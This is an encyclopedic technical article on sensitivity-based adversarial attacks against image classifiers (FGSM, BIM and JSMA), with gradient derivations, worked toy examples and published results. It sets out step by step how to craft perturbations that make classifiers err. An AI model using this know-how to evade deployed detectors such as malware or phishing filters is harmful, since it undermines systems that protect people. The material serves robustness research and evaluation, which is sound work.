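# Sensitivity-based adversarial attacks: FGSM, BIM and JSMA

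## Classifiers, input gradients and small changes to an input

Sensitivity-based adversarial attacks slightly change an input to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker computes derivatives of the classifier, which measure how strongly its output responds to each part of the input, and uses them to decide which parts to change and in which direction. The three best-known methods date from 2014 to 2016. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every part of the input by the same small amount in one step. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats a smaller version of that step many times, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few parts of the input. Most research on them concerns images, but they apply to any classifier whose output has usable derivatives.

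### From pixels to a loss

A classifier takes a list of numbers, its features, and returns a label. For a grey-scale image each feature is the brightness of one pixel, so an image from MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits common in the early papers, has 784 features. A colour image has three per pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a neural-network classifier in two stages. The layers of the network first turn the features into one score per class, and these scores are the logits. A fixed function, softmax, then turns the logits z into probabilities p that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

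pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*). In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

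The following example uses a toy classifier that assigns a four-pixel image to class A or class B. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the image has the values (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights (1, 2, 0, −1) for A and (−1, 1, 1, 0) for B. The logits are 1.4 for A and 1.1 for B, so the classifier predicts A with a probability of 0.57. The correct class is A, so the loss is 0.55.

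### The derivative with respect to the input

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, which requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards, from the loss through the last layer to the first. Applying the chain rule one step further, with the weights held fixed, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each input feature. Together, these derivatives form the input gradient. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier attacks as using the gradients that normally update the network's parameters to update the input instead.

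In the toy classifier, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the true one. That gives −0.43 for A and +0.43 for B. The derivative for a weight is the logit derivative for its class times the pixel the weight applies to. The derivative for a pixel is found by multiplying each class's logit derivative by that class's weight for the pixel and adding the results. The input gradient is (−0.85, −0.43, 0.43, 0.43). Brightening the third or fourth pixel therefore raises the loss, while brightening the first or second lowers it, with the first having about twice the effect of the second.

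Hidden layers lengthen the chain without changing its logic. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013 and went online in 2017, worked out the case of a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1. For feature i the derivative of the output is

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

Here δₖ is the value of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from the feature to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the output. The sum covers every route from the feature to the output. The factors g(1 − g) and δₖ(1 − δₖ) are the slopes of the units' S-shaped curves, and they shrink towards zero as a unit's value approaches 0 or 1.

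The input gradient combines all the classes into one number per feature, whereas the Jacobian is a table with a row for each class output and a column for each feature. Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian the forward derivative. For the logits of the toy classifier, it is the two rows of weights.

### Adversarial examples and how far they lie from the original

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change is called a perturbation, and researchers mostly use three distances to measure its size. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature, the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 distance is the number of features that differ. The table shows three perturbations of the four-pixel image.

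| Perturbation (pixels from 0 to 1) | L∞ | L2 | L0 | Logits (A, B) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.0, 1.2 | B |
| (−0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2, 1.3 | B |
| (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.8, 1.0 | A |

All three changes have the same L2 length. The first alters many pixels slightly, the second alters a single pixel by a large amount, and both make the classifier give a wrong answer. Which of these two is smaller depends on the measure. The third is the first with its signs reversed, so it is the same size on every measure, but it makes the classifier more confident in the right answer.

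Reported distances are easy to misread because papers use different pixel scales. Carlini and Wagner use pixel values from 0 to 1, while Kurakin and colleagues use values from 0 to 255. An L∞ distance of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale is about 0.063 on the 0 to 1 scale. None of the three measures tracks human vision closely. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly, and they use these three because earlier work did.

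In the survey *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) argue that small perturbations matter more for robustness, the ability of a model to keep working when its input shifts a little, than for security. They reason that in many deployed systems no person looks at the inputs, so an attacker gains little from subtlety. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or remove it. Their view seems right for most of the experiments on FGSM, BIM and JSMA, which measure how a model behaves near known images and seldom cover an attacker's other options.

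Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the class the attacker chose. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, but the difference is large with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The choice of target also affects the results, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for targeted attacks on a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

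Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attack as one with minimal knowledge or none, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. FGSM, BIM and JSMA are white-box attacks in a slightly narrower sense. They need the architecture and the weights to compute derivatives, but Papernot and colleagues point out that JSMA does not need the training data. Few real attackers know even the architecture and weights. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case and evaluate defences. It also describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking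 or blurring images.

### From spam filters to FGSM, JSMA and BIM

Deliberate evasion of classifiers is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers, one by Dalvi and colleagues and one by Lowd and Meek, that showed how to get messages past linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to evade classifiers.

Biggio and colleagues considered a detector that scores each file and flags it as malicious when the score is high enough. Their attack starts from a malicious sample and takes a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the new point is further from the original than a set limit, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats these steps until progress stops, much as BIM does. A classifier's score is unreliable in regions where it had no training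 data, and the descent can stall there before the sample evades detection. To counter this, they added a term that pulls the sample towards known harmless ones, though this requires more changes to the file. They also described an attacker who cannot see the classifier and trains a substitute on similar data, preferably with labels from the real system. Their main test was malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and they concluded that such detectors are easy to evade.

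The other group coined the term "adversarial example". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest change r, in L2 distance, that would make a network assign a chosen label l to an image x while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum in its place:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

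The first part penalises large changes and the second penalises any label other than l. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses a short history of gradients to estimate how the function curves. The constant c needs a search of its own. If it is too large, the image barely moves and keeps its old label; if it is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than it need be. So the procedure runs a complete optimisation for one value of c, checks the label, adjusts c and starts again. (Szegedy and colleagues write of finding the minimum c. With c multiplying the size of the change, the closest adversarial example should come from the largest c that still works.)

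It succeeded on every sample they tried. They altered assorted photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled them "ostrich", although the photographs looked unchanged. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels. It averaged 0.0065 over 64 images on the 0 to 1 scale, or less than two brightness levels out of 255. For one small MNIST network, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training set to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. The network was robust to changes in almost any direction but very fragile in a few, which an attacker needs derivatives to find.

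L-BFGS is flexible but slow. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that one can use another measure of similarity in the objective, or add conditions, without changing the rest of the method. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested training networks on adversarial examples to make them more robust, which requires new examples throughout training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) judged this impractical with such a slow search in the inner loop. They introduced FGSM, which needs only one pass of backpropagation per image but is not designed to find the smallest perturbation. Papernot and colleagues followed in 2015 with JSMA, designed for targeted attacks that change few features. Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM in 2016 while testing whether adversarial images still work after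 being printed and photographed.

### Where the grouping comes from

These three methods are treated as a family largely because of the 2018 survey by Serban and colleagues. It divides attacks that modify a real input mainly into those that search for an adversarial example by optimisation and those that exploit sensitive features. It places L-BFGS in the first group and FGSM, JSMA and BIM in the second. A later survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), keeps the division and finds that most attacks using noise-like perturbations rely on sensitivity analysis. It describes sensitivity-based attacks as generally faster and simpler than optimisation attacks, but says they require full knowledge of the model.

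The distinction between sensitivity attacks and optimisation attacks is weak. Serban and colleagues say that sensitivity attacks also use optimisation, but aim to find sensitive features or directions first and then build the example from them. This fits JSMA, which scores features before changing any, but fits BIM badly, because BIM increases the loss step by step within a fixed limit, as an optimiser would. The same catalogue lists projected gradient descent (PGD) as an optimisation attack, although PGD in its usual L∞ form is BIM from a random starting point. NIST also classes FGSM and its iterated form as optimisation attacks, and describes FGSM as a single iteration of gradient descent.

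A more useful way to compare the methods is by what each holds fixed. L-BFGS fixes the label and looks for the smallest change that produces it. FGSM and BIM limit the size of the change and try to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible within that limit. JSMA also fixes the label, but it uses a quick ranking to choose which features to change and doesn't solve for the smallest change. "Sensitivity-based" is a fair name for FGSM, BIM and JSMA, although all three also do some optimising.

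### Current use

Today these methods serve mostly as tests. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes FGSM as a lightweight baseline suited to teaching and benchmarks, and PGD as the stronger reference for white-box evaluation. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses both to measure a new classifier's accuracy on MNIST at L∞ limits from 0 to 0.4, with pixels from 0 to 1. FGSM is also used in security audits outside computer vision. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) made it the main gradient-based test in an audit of models that predict patient outcomes, and had AI agents write and run the attack from a specification.

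## How a gradient is turned into a perturbation

FGSM and BIM use the input gradient, while JSMA uses the Jacobian. The attacker then needs a rule for converting these derivatives into pixel changes, and the right rule depends on the distance metric used to limit the change.

### The loss gradient and the Jacobian

A single backward pass from the loss gives the whole input gradient. A backward pass from one logit gives only that class's row of the Jacobian, so computing the full Jacobian takes ten passes for a digit classifier and a thousand for an ImageNet classifier. Papernot and colleagues instead worked forward, differentiating the first hidden layer with respect to each pixel, then each later layer in terms of the one before it, until they reached the output. Both methods give the same Jacobian but require different amounts of computation.

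The chain rule connects the two measurements. Write the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to logit i as pᵢ − tᵢ, where the label tᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Pixels affect the loss only through the logits, so the input gradient is

∇ₓ loss = Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ) ∇ₓ zᵢ

Each ∇ₓ zᵢ is one row of the Jacobian. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the same formula with the true class's term written separately. The toy classifier's input gradient was a weighted sum of this kind, −0.43 times the row for A, (1, 2, 0, −1), plus 0.43 times the row for B, (−1, 1, 1, 0).

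FGSM therefore works from one fixed mixture of the rows. The true class has a negative weight, and the wrong classes have positive weights that add up to the same size, divided in proportion to their current probabilities. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class true, the weights are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so the second class has more influence on the gradient than the third. If brightening a pixel lowers the second logit at a rate of 1, raises the third at a rate of 3 and does not change the first, the pixel's entry in the input gradient is only about 0.03, because the two effects nearly cancel. JSMA keeps the target's row separate from the others. If the target is the third class, JSMA ranks the same pixel highly, because the target's logit rises at a rate of 3 while the others fall at a combined rate of 1.

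An attacker can also use the loss gradient to target a specific class, by replacing the true label with the target and lowering the loss. The weights in the example then become 0.67, 0.24 and −0.91. The target's row now dominates, though softmax still sets the proportions. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) describes such an attack in two stages. The loss determines a direction in logit space, and the Jacobian maps it to a direction in pixel space. If the softmax is very sharp, the pixel direction reduces to the target's row minus the row of the currently predicted class.

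The Jacobian also contains information that a single loss gradient lacks, such as which input direction changes the logits most overall. The same paper tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that perturbations from a ten-step attack aligned strongly with such directions. A single input gradient is generally a poor approximation to these directions.

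The loss gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. The weights of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class, so the entire gradient is scaled by that factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the factor for language models, which train on the same loss. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't affect it unless the computer rounds entries to zero. Croce and Hein found this form of gradient masking in a published CIFAR-10 model, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. The attack measured robustness much more accurately once they had divided all the logits by a constant, which never changes the predicted label. The rows of the logit Jacobian do not contain the factor 1 − p_y, so they don't shrink in this way as confidence grows.

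Individual rows of the Jacobian have a different weakness, which is that they can change while the predictions stay the same. Softmax returns the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount, so adding any function of the image to all the logits leaves every prediction unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this changes every row of the Jacobian but not the loss gradient, where the addition cancels because the weights in the mixture sum to zero. If we add twice the first pixel's brightness to both logits of the toy classifier, B's row changes from (−1, 1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 0). Read alone, the new row suggests that brightening the first pixel favours B, but brightening it still favours A as much as before.

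JSMA compares the target's row with the sum of the others, so a shift common to every row also affects this comparison. With ten classes, the sum shifts by nine times as much as the target's row. Two networks that agree on every probability could therefore produce different JSMA rankings. Differentiating the probabilities would remove the ambiguity, but Papernot and colleagues avoided this because softmax produced extreme derivatives, which made their saliency maps less accurate than those computed from the layer before it.

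### The best step under each distance

Write g for the input gradient and δ for the perturbation. For small changes,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Only the sum depends on the perturbation, so the best step is the one that makes the sum as large as the limit allows.

Under an L∞ limit, each feature can move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. The best move for feature i is the full ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, which contributes ε|gᵢ| to the gain. A feature with a tiny derivative therefore moves as far as one with a large derivative. The total gain is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of its absolute values). Goodfellow and colleagues built FGSM on this step.

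An L2 limit caps the length of the whole perturbation δ at ρ, so changing one feature more leaves less room to change the others. The sum Σᵢgᵢδᵢ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so for a given length of δ it is largest when δ points along g. A step of length ρ in that direction makes the sum ρ times the L2 norm of g, and each feature changes in proportion to its derivative.

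A limit on the number of changed features must be paired with a limit on how far each one may move, because otherwise changing a single pixel could raise the linear estimate without bound. If the attacker may change k features by up to c each, the best choice is the k features whose entries in g have the largest absolute values, and the estimate rises by c times the sum of those values. A limit on the total change (the L1 distance) also concentrates the perturbation. A unit of change raises the estimate most when applied to the feature whose entry has the largest absolute value, so the attacker makes the whole change there.

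The L∞, L2 and L1 results follow from one rule. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the best small step increases the loss by the size limit times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of L∞ is L1, the dual of L2 is L2, and the dual of L1 is L∞, which is the largest absolute entry. The rule does not cover the L0 distance, which is a count and not a true norm.

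For the gradient (0.4, −0.1, 0.05, −0.3), an L∞ step of 0.1 is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which gives a gain of 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085. This step has a Euclidean length of 0.2. An L2 step of the same length is about (0.156, −0.039, 0.020, −0.117) and gives a gain of about 0.102. The L∞ step has a total change of 0.4, and applying all of that change to the first feature gives a gain of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

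These figures do not rank the attacks, although they seem to favour changing a single feature. The table rescales the other two steps to match the L∞ step on one measure at a time. The single-feature change moves one pixel by 0.4, which is four times the L∞ limit and twice the L2 limit.

| Held equal for all three steps | Gain: equal moves by sign | Gain: along the gradient | Gain: first feature only |
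|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| Euclidean length, 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.080 |
| Total change, 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.124 | 0.160 |

Comparing steps under a single norm favours the step that is optimal for that norm, but comparing them under different norms at the same numerical ε is no fairer. A sign step on a 784-pixel image has a Euclidean length of 28ε, whereas an L2 attack limited to ε can move only ε. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives the wider range of perturbations under L∞ as the reason many studies choose that norm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both the norm and the radius as modelling assumptions, because different norms can express very different ideas of a small change. The application, not the gradient, determines whether an attacker can alter every pixel slightly or a few pixels heavily.

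The gains are more useful for comparing images under one attack. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) argues that images with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable to gradient attacks, provided the gradient is measured in the norm that matches the attack, which is L1 for signed steps and L2 for steps along the gradient.

The derivation also does not account for the range of pixel values. A white pixel cannot get brighter, so the attacker cannot use a large positive derivative there. This matters on MNIST, where most pixels are close to fully black or fully white.

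### Saliency maps for explaining and for attacking

Researchers were already using the same derivatives to explain predictions. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of one class. In a linear classifier, the size of each weight gives this ranking. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated the class score near the image with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image is in colour. Computing the map takes one backward pass.

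They took a high value to mean that a small change to that pixel would strongly affect the score, and expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network had been trained only on image labels and never on object positions. The maps clearly contain information about where objects are, but this result is weaker evidence that they show which pixels would change the network's answer.

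In the toy classifier, a pixel's saliency can be a poor guide to whether changing it will change the answer. Simonyan and colleagues' method gives the map (1, 2, 0, 1) for class A, so the second pixel ranks highest. But darkening that pixel by 0.2 lowers both logits and leaves A ahead by 1.0 to 0.9. Darkening the first pixel by the same amount lowers A's logit and raises B's, which changes the answer to B. The third pixel has a saliency of zero for A, yet brightening it by 0.4 also changes the answer to B, because it raises B's logit from 1.1 to 1.5.

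An explanatory map leaves out the sign of each derivative and the effect on competing classes, both of which an attacker needs. In companion work that generated an image typical of a class, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class's raw score instead of its probability because they did not want to raise the probability by lowering other classes' scores. An attacker benefits from lowering those scores. Papernot and colleagues adapted saliency maps to meet these needs, so that JSMA favours features that raise the target class's output while lowering the combined output of the others.

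Some saliency maps can be read almost as instructions for changing an image. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) displayed a map's positive values in colour and read them as colour changes that would raise the network's logits. For a desert scene that the network had labelled "lakeside", these changes were bluer clouds and a more orange sky. They inferred that the network was treating the clouds as water and the sky as shore. But their method altered the backward pass to get clearer pictures, so the values are not true derivatives and do not predict how much the logits would rise.

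A map can also look convincing without reflecting how the classifier decides. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a network by adding the same quantity to all its logits. The output probabilities stayed the same, but the heatmap meant to locate a football in a photograph changed radically. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients in ordinary networks look meaningful because the logits happen to model what images of each class look like. The maps became clearer when they trained networks to model this better and deteriorated when they made the modelling worse. They recommend testing a map by deleting pixels and measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy, since the change in a logit alone has the same ambiguity as the map.

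### What a derivative leaves out

An attack changes the input by a finite amount, so the derivative gives only a linear estimate of its effect on the loss. For the toy classifier, the perturbation (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1) has an estimated effect of +0.21 and a true effect of +0.24. The estimate is close because the logits are linear and only the softmax and logarithm are nonlinear.

Hidden layers can make the discrepancy much larger. Papernot and colleagues trained a small network on the logical AND of two inputs between 0 and 1. Its output was 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), an average slope of about 14. Continuing at that slope for another 0.1 would take the output well above 2, but it cannot exceed 1. Near (1, 0), the derivative is small, so extrapolating from it would miss most of the steep rise between 0.37 and 0.43.

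*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) bounds the error of the linear estimate. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the true maximum gain under an L∞ limit lies within (β/2)dε² of the estimate, where d is the number of features. Halving ε halves the estimated gain but cuts the possible error to a quarter, which is a reason to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The bound assumes a smooth function, but many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so their gradients jump where a unit's input crosses zero.

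Derivatives can also vanish. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of 1 − exp(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1, so a gradient map would show x as nearly irrelevant there. In an example from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a ReLU unit has an input of −2, so its output and gradient are both zero, although raising the input above zero would activate it. Differentiating the logits avoids the flattening that softmax causes, but it cannot recover a derivative that an inactive hidden unit has blocked.

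Such flattening is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the brightness of images from zero to its original level and measured the response of Inception, an image classifier. For most images, the response flattened at about a fifth of the original brightness, even when the final score was well below 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) argues that plain gradients can therefore give no credit to a feature that changed the network's output between a blank baseline and the image. It proposes integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path between the two.

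This objection is weaker against an attack than against an explanation. An explanation has to account for how the present output arose, while an attacker wants to know what a further small change will do, which in a flat region is very little. With 1 − exp(−5x), moving from x = 1 to 0.9 lowers the output by 0.0044, and the derivative predicts 0.0034. The derivative is less accurate for larger steps. Moving from x = 1 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.075, more than four times the predicted 0.017.

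Finally, each derivative measures the effect of one feature while the others stay fixed. *IG2* (2024) considers the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the point (3, 3), where the output is 3. The derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so changing x₂ appears useless for lowering the output. But lowering x₁ alone can't bring the output below 2, because x₂ − 1 is still 2. Any lower output requires lowering both features. Once x₁ is below 2, the derivative becomes 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. BIM and JSMA can pick up this kind of interaction because they recompute their derivatives after each change, whereas FGSM computes its whole perturbation from the derivatives at the starting point.

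## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation behind it

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from the theory that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. FGSM is still a standard test, but researchers have raised serious objections to this explanation, and evidence that the method works does not always support the theory.

### Computing the perturbation

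The attacker needs an image x, its true label y and a limit ε. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, and a backward pass gives the input gradient. The attacker replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, multiplies the signs by ε and adds the result to the image. The last step is clipping, which moves any pixel that has left the valid range back to the nearest end of it:

x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)))

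The 2014 formula leaves out the clipping.

For the toy classifier, ε = 0.1 gives the earlier perturbation (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1), which changes the answer from A to B. With ε = 0.3, the first pixel would fall from 0.2 to −0.1. Clipping raises it to 0, making the final image (0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7). B's logit then exceeds A's by 1.0, compared with 1.2 without clipping.

FGSM does not check whether the perturbation changes the label. It moves the full distance ε, even though any step above 0.06 would change this image's label, and it returns the image even if the classifier still labels it correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, therefore call the output a "candidate" adversarial image.

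### One-step variants

The same paper compares several attacks that need only one gradient. The targeted form steps against the gradient of the target's loss:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, target))

The other variants change the label, the scaling of the gradient, or both.

| Variant | Label used in the loss | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | True class | +ε × sign of the gradient |
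| Predicted label | Class the network currently predicts | +ε × sign of the gradient |
| Random target | A class picked at random | −ε × sign of the gradient |
| Least likely class | Class with the lowest predicted probability | −ε × sign of the gradient |
| L2-normalised | True class | +ε × gradient ÷ its L2 norm |
| L∞-normalised | True class | +ε × gradient ÷ its largest absolute entry |

Using the predicted label gives the same perturbation as FGSM whenever the network is right, and the attacker doesn't need to know the true class. When the network is wrong, this variant pushes the image away from the wrong answer and may correct the prediction. Targeting the least likely class is more demanding than an untargeted step, which may only change the prediction to a similar class, such as another breed of dog in ImageNet.

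The L∞-normalised step keeps the proportions of the gradient. It stays within FGSM's limit of ε per pixel, but only the most sensitive pixel moves that far. The L2-normalised step has Euclidean length ε. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a step that raises the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which makes the network less certain without favouring any class.

### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. A linear model can violate this expectation. Its output is the weighted sum w·x, and a perturbation δ adds w·δ to it. Suppose that w has n entries whose average absolute size is m, and that the attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign.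 The output then rises by

Σᵢ ε|wᵢ| = εmn

The L∞ distance is ε however many pixels there are, but the effect on the output grows with n.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features. If the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the aligned perturbation shifts the output by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If that output is the difference between two logits, the odds between the two classes change by a factor of about 36,000. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size is εm√n, or about 0.03, if all weights are equally large. The aligned change is therefore √n, or 388, times as effective as noise of the same L∞ size. This fits the earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random noise had almost no effect on a network that could be fooled by much smaller perturbations chosen for the purpose.

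Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography" because a linear model responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals are far stronger. They extended the argument to deep networks by pointing to their design. ReLU units are linear on each side of zero, and maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, are also linear in pieces. Designers choose such units because they are easy to train. They also tune networks of S-shaped units to stay mostly in the steep, nearly straight part of the curve. A perturbation that is optimal for a linear model should therefore damage a deep network too.

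### Why FGSM is exact for logistic regression

Logistic regression is a two-class model with a single weighted sum, s = w·x + b. With labels y of +1 and −1, its loss is log(1 + exp(−ys)). The loss falls steadily as ys rises, so the attacker only has to make ys as small as possible. Since ys is exactly linear in the pixels, the sign step does this for an ε of any size, and the largest loss within the limit is

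log(1 + exp(−(ys − ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|)))

The logarithm and the exponential change the gradient's length but not the signs of its components, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the L∞ box. The perturbation is still the most damaging one allowed after clipping, because each pixel affects s independently of the others.

The toy classifier has two classes, so the same reasoning applies to the difference between its logits. The weights for A minus those for B are (2, 1, −1, −1), and their absolute values sum to 5. A leads by 0.3, and each unit of ε reduces the lead by 5, so the prediction changes once ε exceeds 0.3/5 = 0.06. With more than two classes, the guarantee fails even if every logit is linear. The input gradient mixes the classes' weights in proportions that change with the class probabilities, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that one perturbation usually cannot align with the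 weights of every class.

### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of unmodified digits and 99% of digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. The table adds their results for ten-class classifiers.

| Model and data | ε | Error after FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
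| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The deep networks made somewhat fewer errors than the shallow classifier but were much more confident in them.

Some of these perturbations are large. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.25 moves each pixel by a quarter of the full range, or about 64 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Before clipping, the root-mean-square change is also 0.25, more than four times the 0.058 with which Szegedy and colleagues had reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the size on the grounds that nearly every MNIST pixel represents either "ink" or "no ink", so a change of 0.25 leaves that meaning clear and people can still read the digits. This is a fair defence of the test, but the perturbations are still visible.

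The CIFAR-10 figure uses yet another scale. After preprocessing, the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The ImageNet demonstration came much closer to the argument about precision. Its ε of 0.007 matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image after conversion to the input scale of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and it was enough to change the label of a photograph. (On a scale from 0 to 1 that step would be 0.004, so GoogLeNet's inputs presumably span a range about twice as wide.)

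One demonstration image does not show how often FGSM succeeds. Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63% to 69% on Inception v3, a later ImageNet classifier, after FGSM with ε between 2 and 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. FGSM is therefore effective even when the perturbation is almost invisible, but a large network still classifies about a third of the images correctly.

### How well a straight line predicts the damage

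The 2014 paper claims that networks are linear enough near an image for a single gradient step to cause a misclassification, and that this linearity is the main reason adversarial examples exist. The success rates support the first claim but are weak evidence for the second, since a step could succeed for many reasons.

Goodfellow and colleagues found more direct evidence by moving an MNIST image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotting all ten logits against ε. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the network's wrong answers held over a wide range of ε. This counts against a suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images, as rational numbers are scattered among the reals. But the plot covered only one image and one network.

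Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the linear estimate more broadly in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the method and strength of regularisation (penalties or other constraints on a model during training). They then attacked the networks using PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.5% of the pixel range, just over one brightness level. The average size of the loss gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the regularisation method. Penalising the gradient also protected networks against iterated attacks about as well as training on adversarial examples did. For changes this small, the gradient at the original image seems to account for most of a network's vulnerability.

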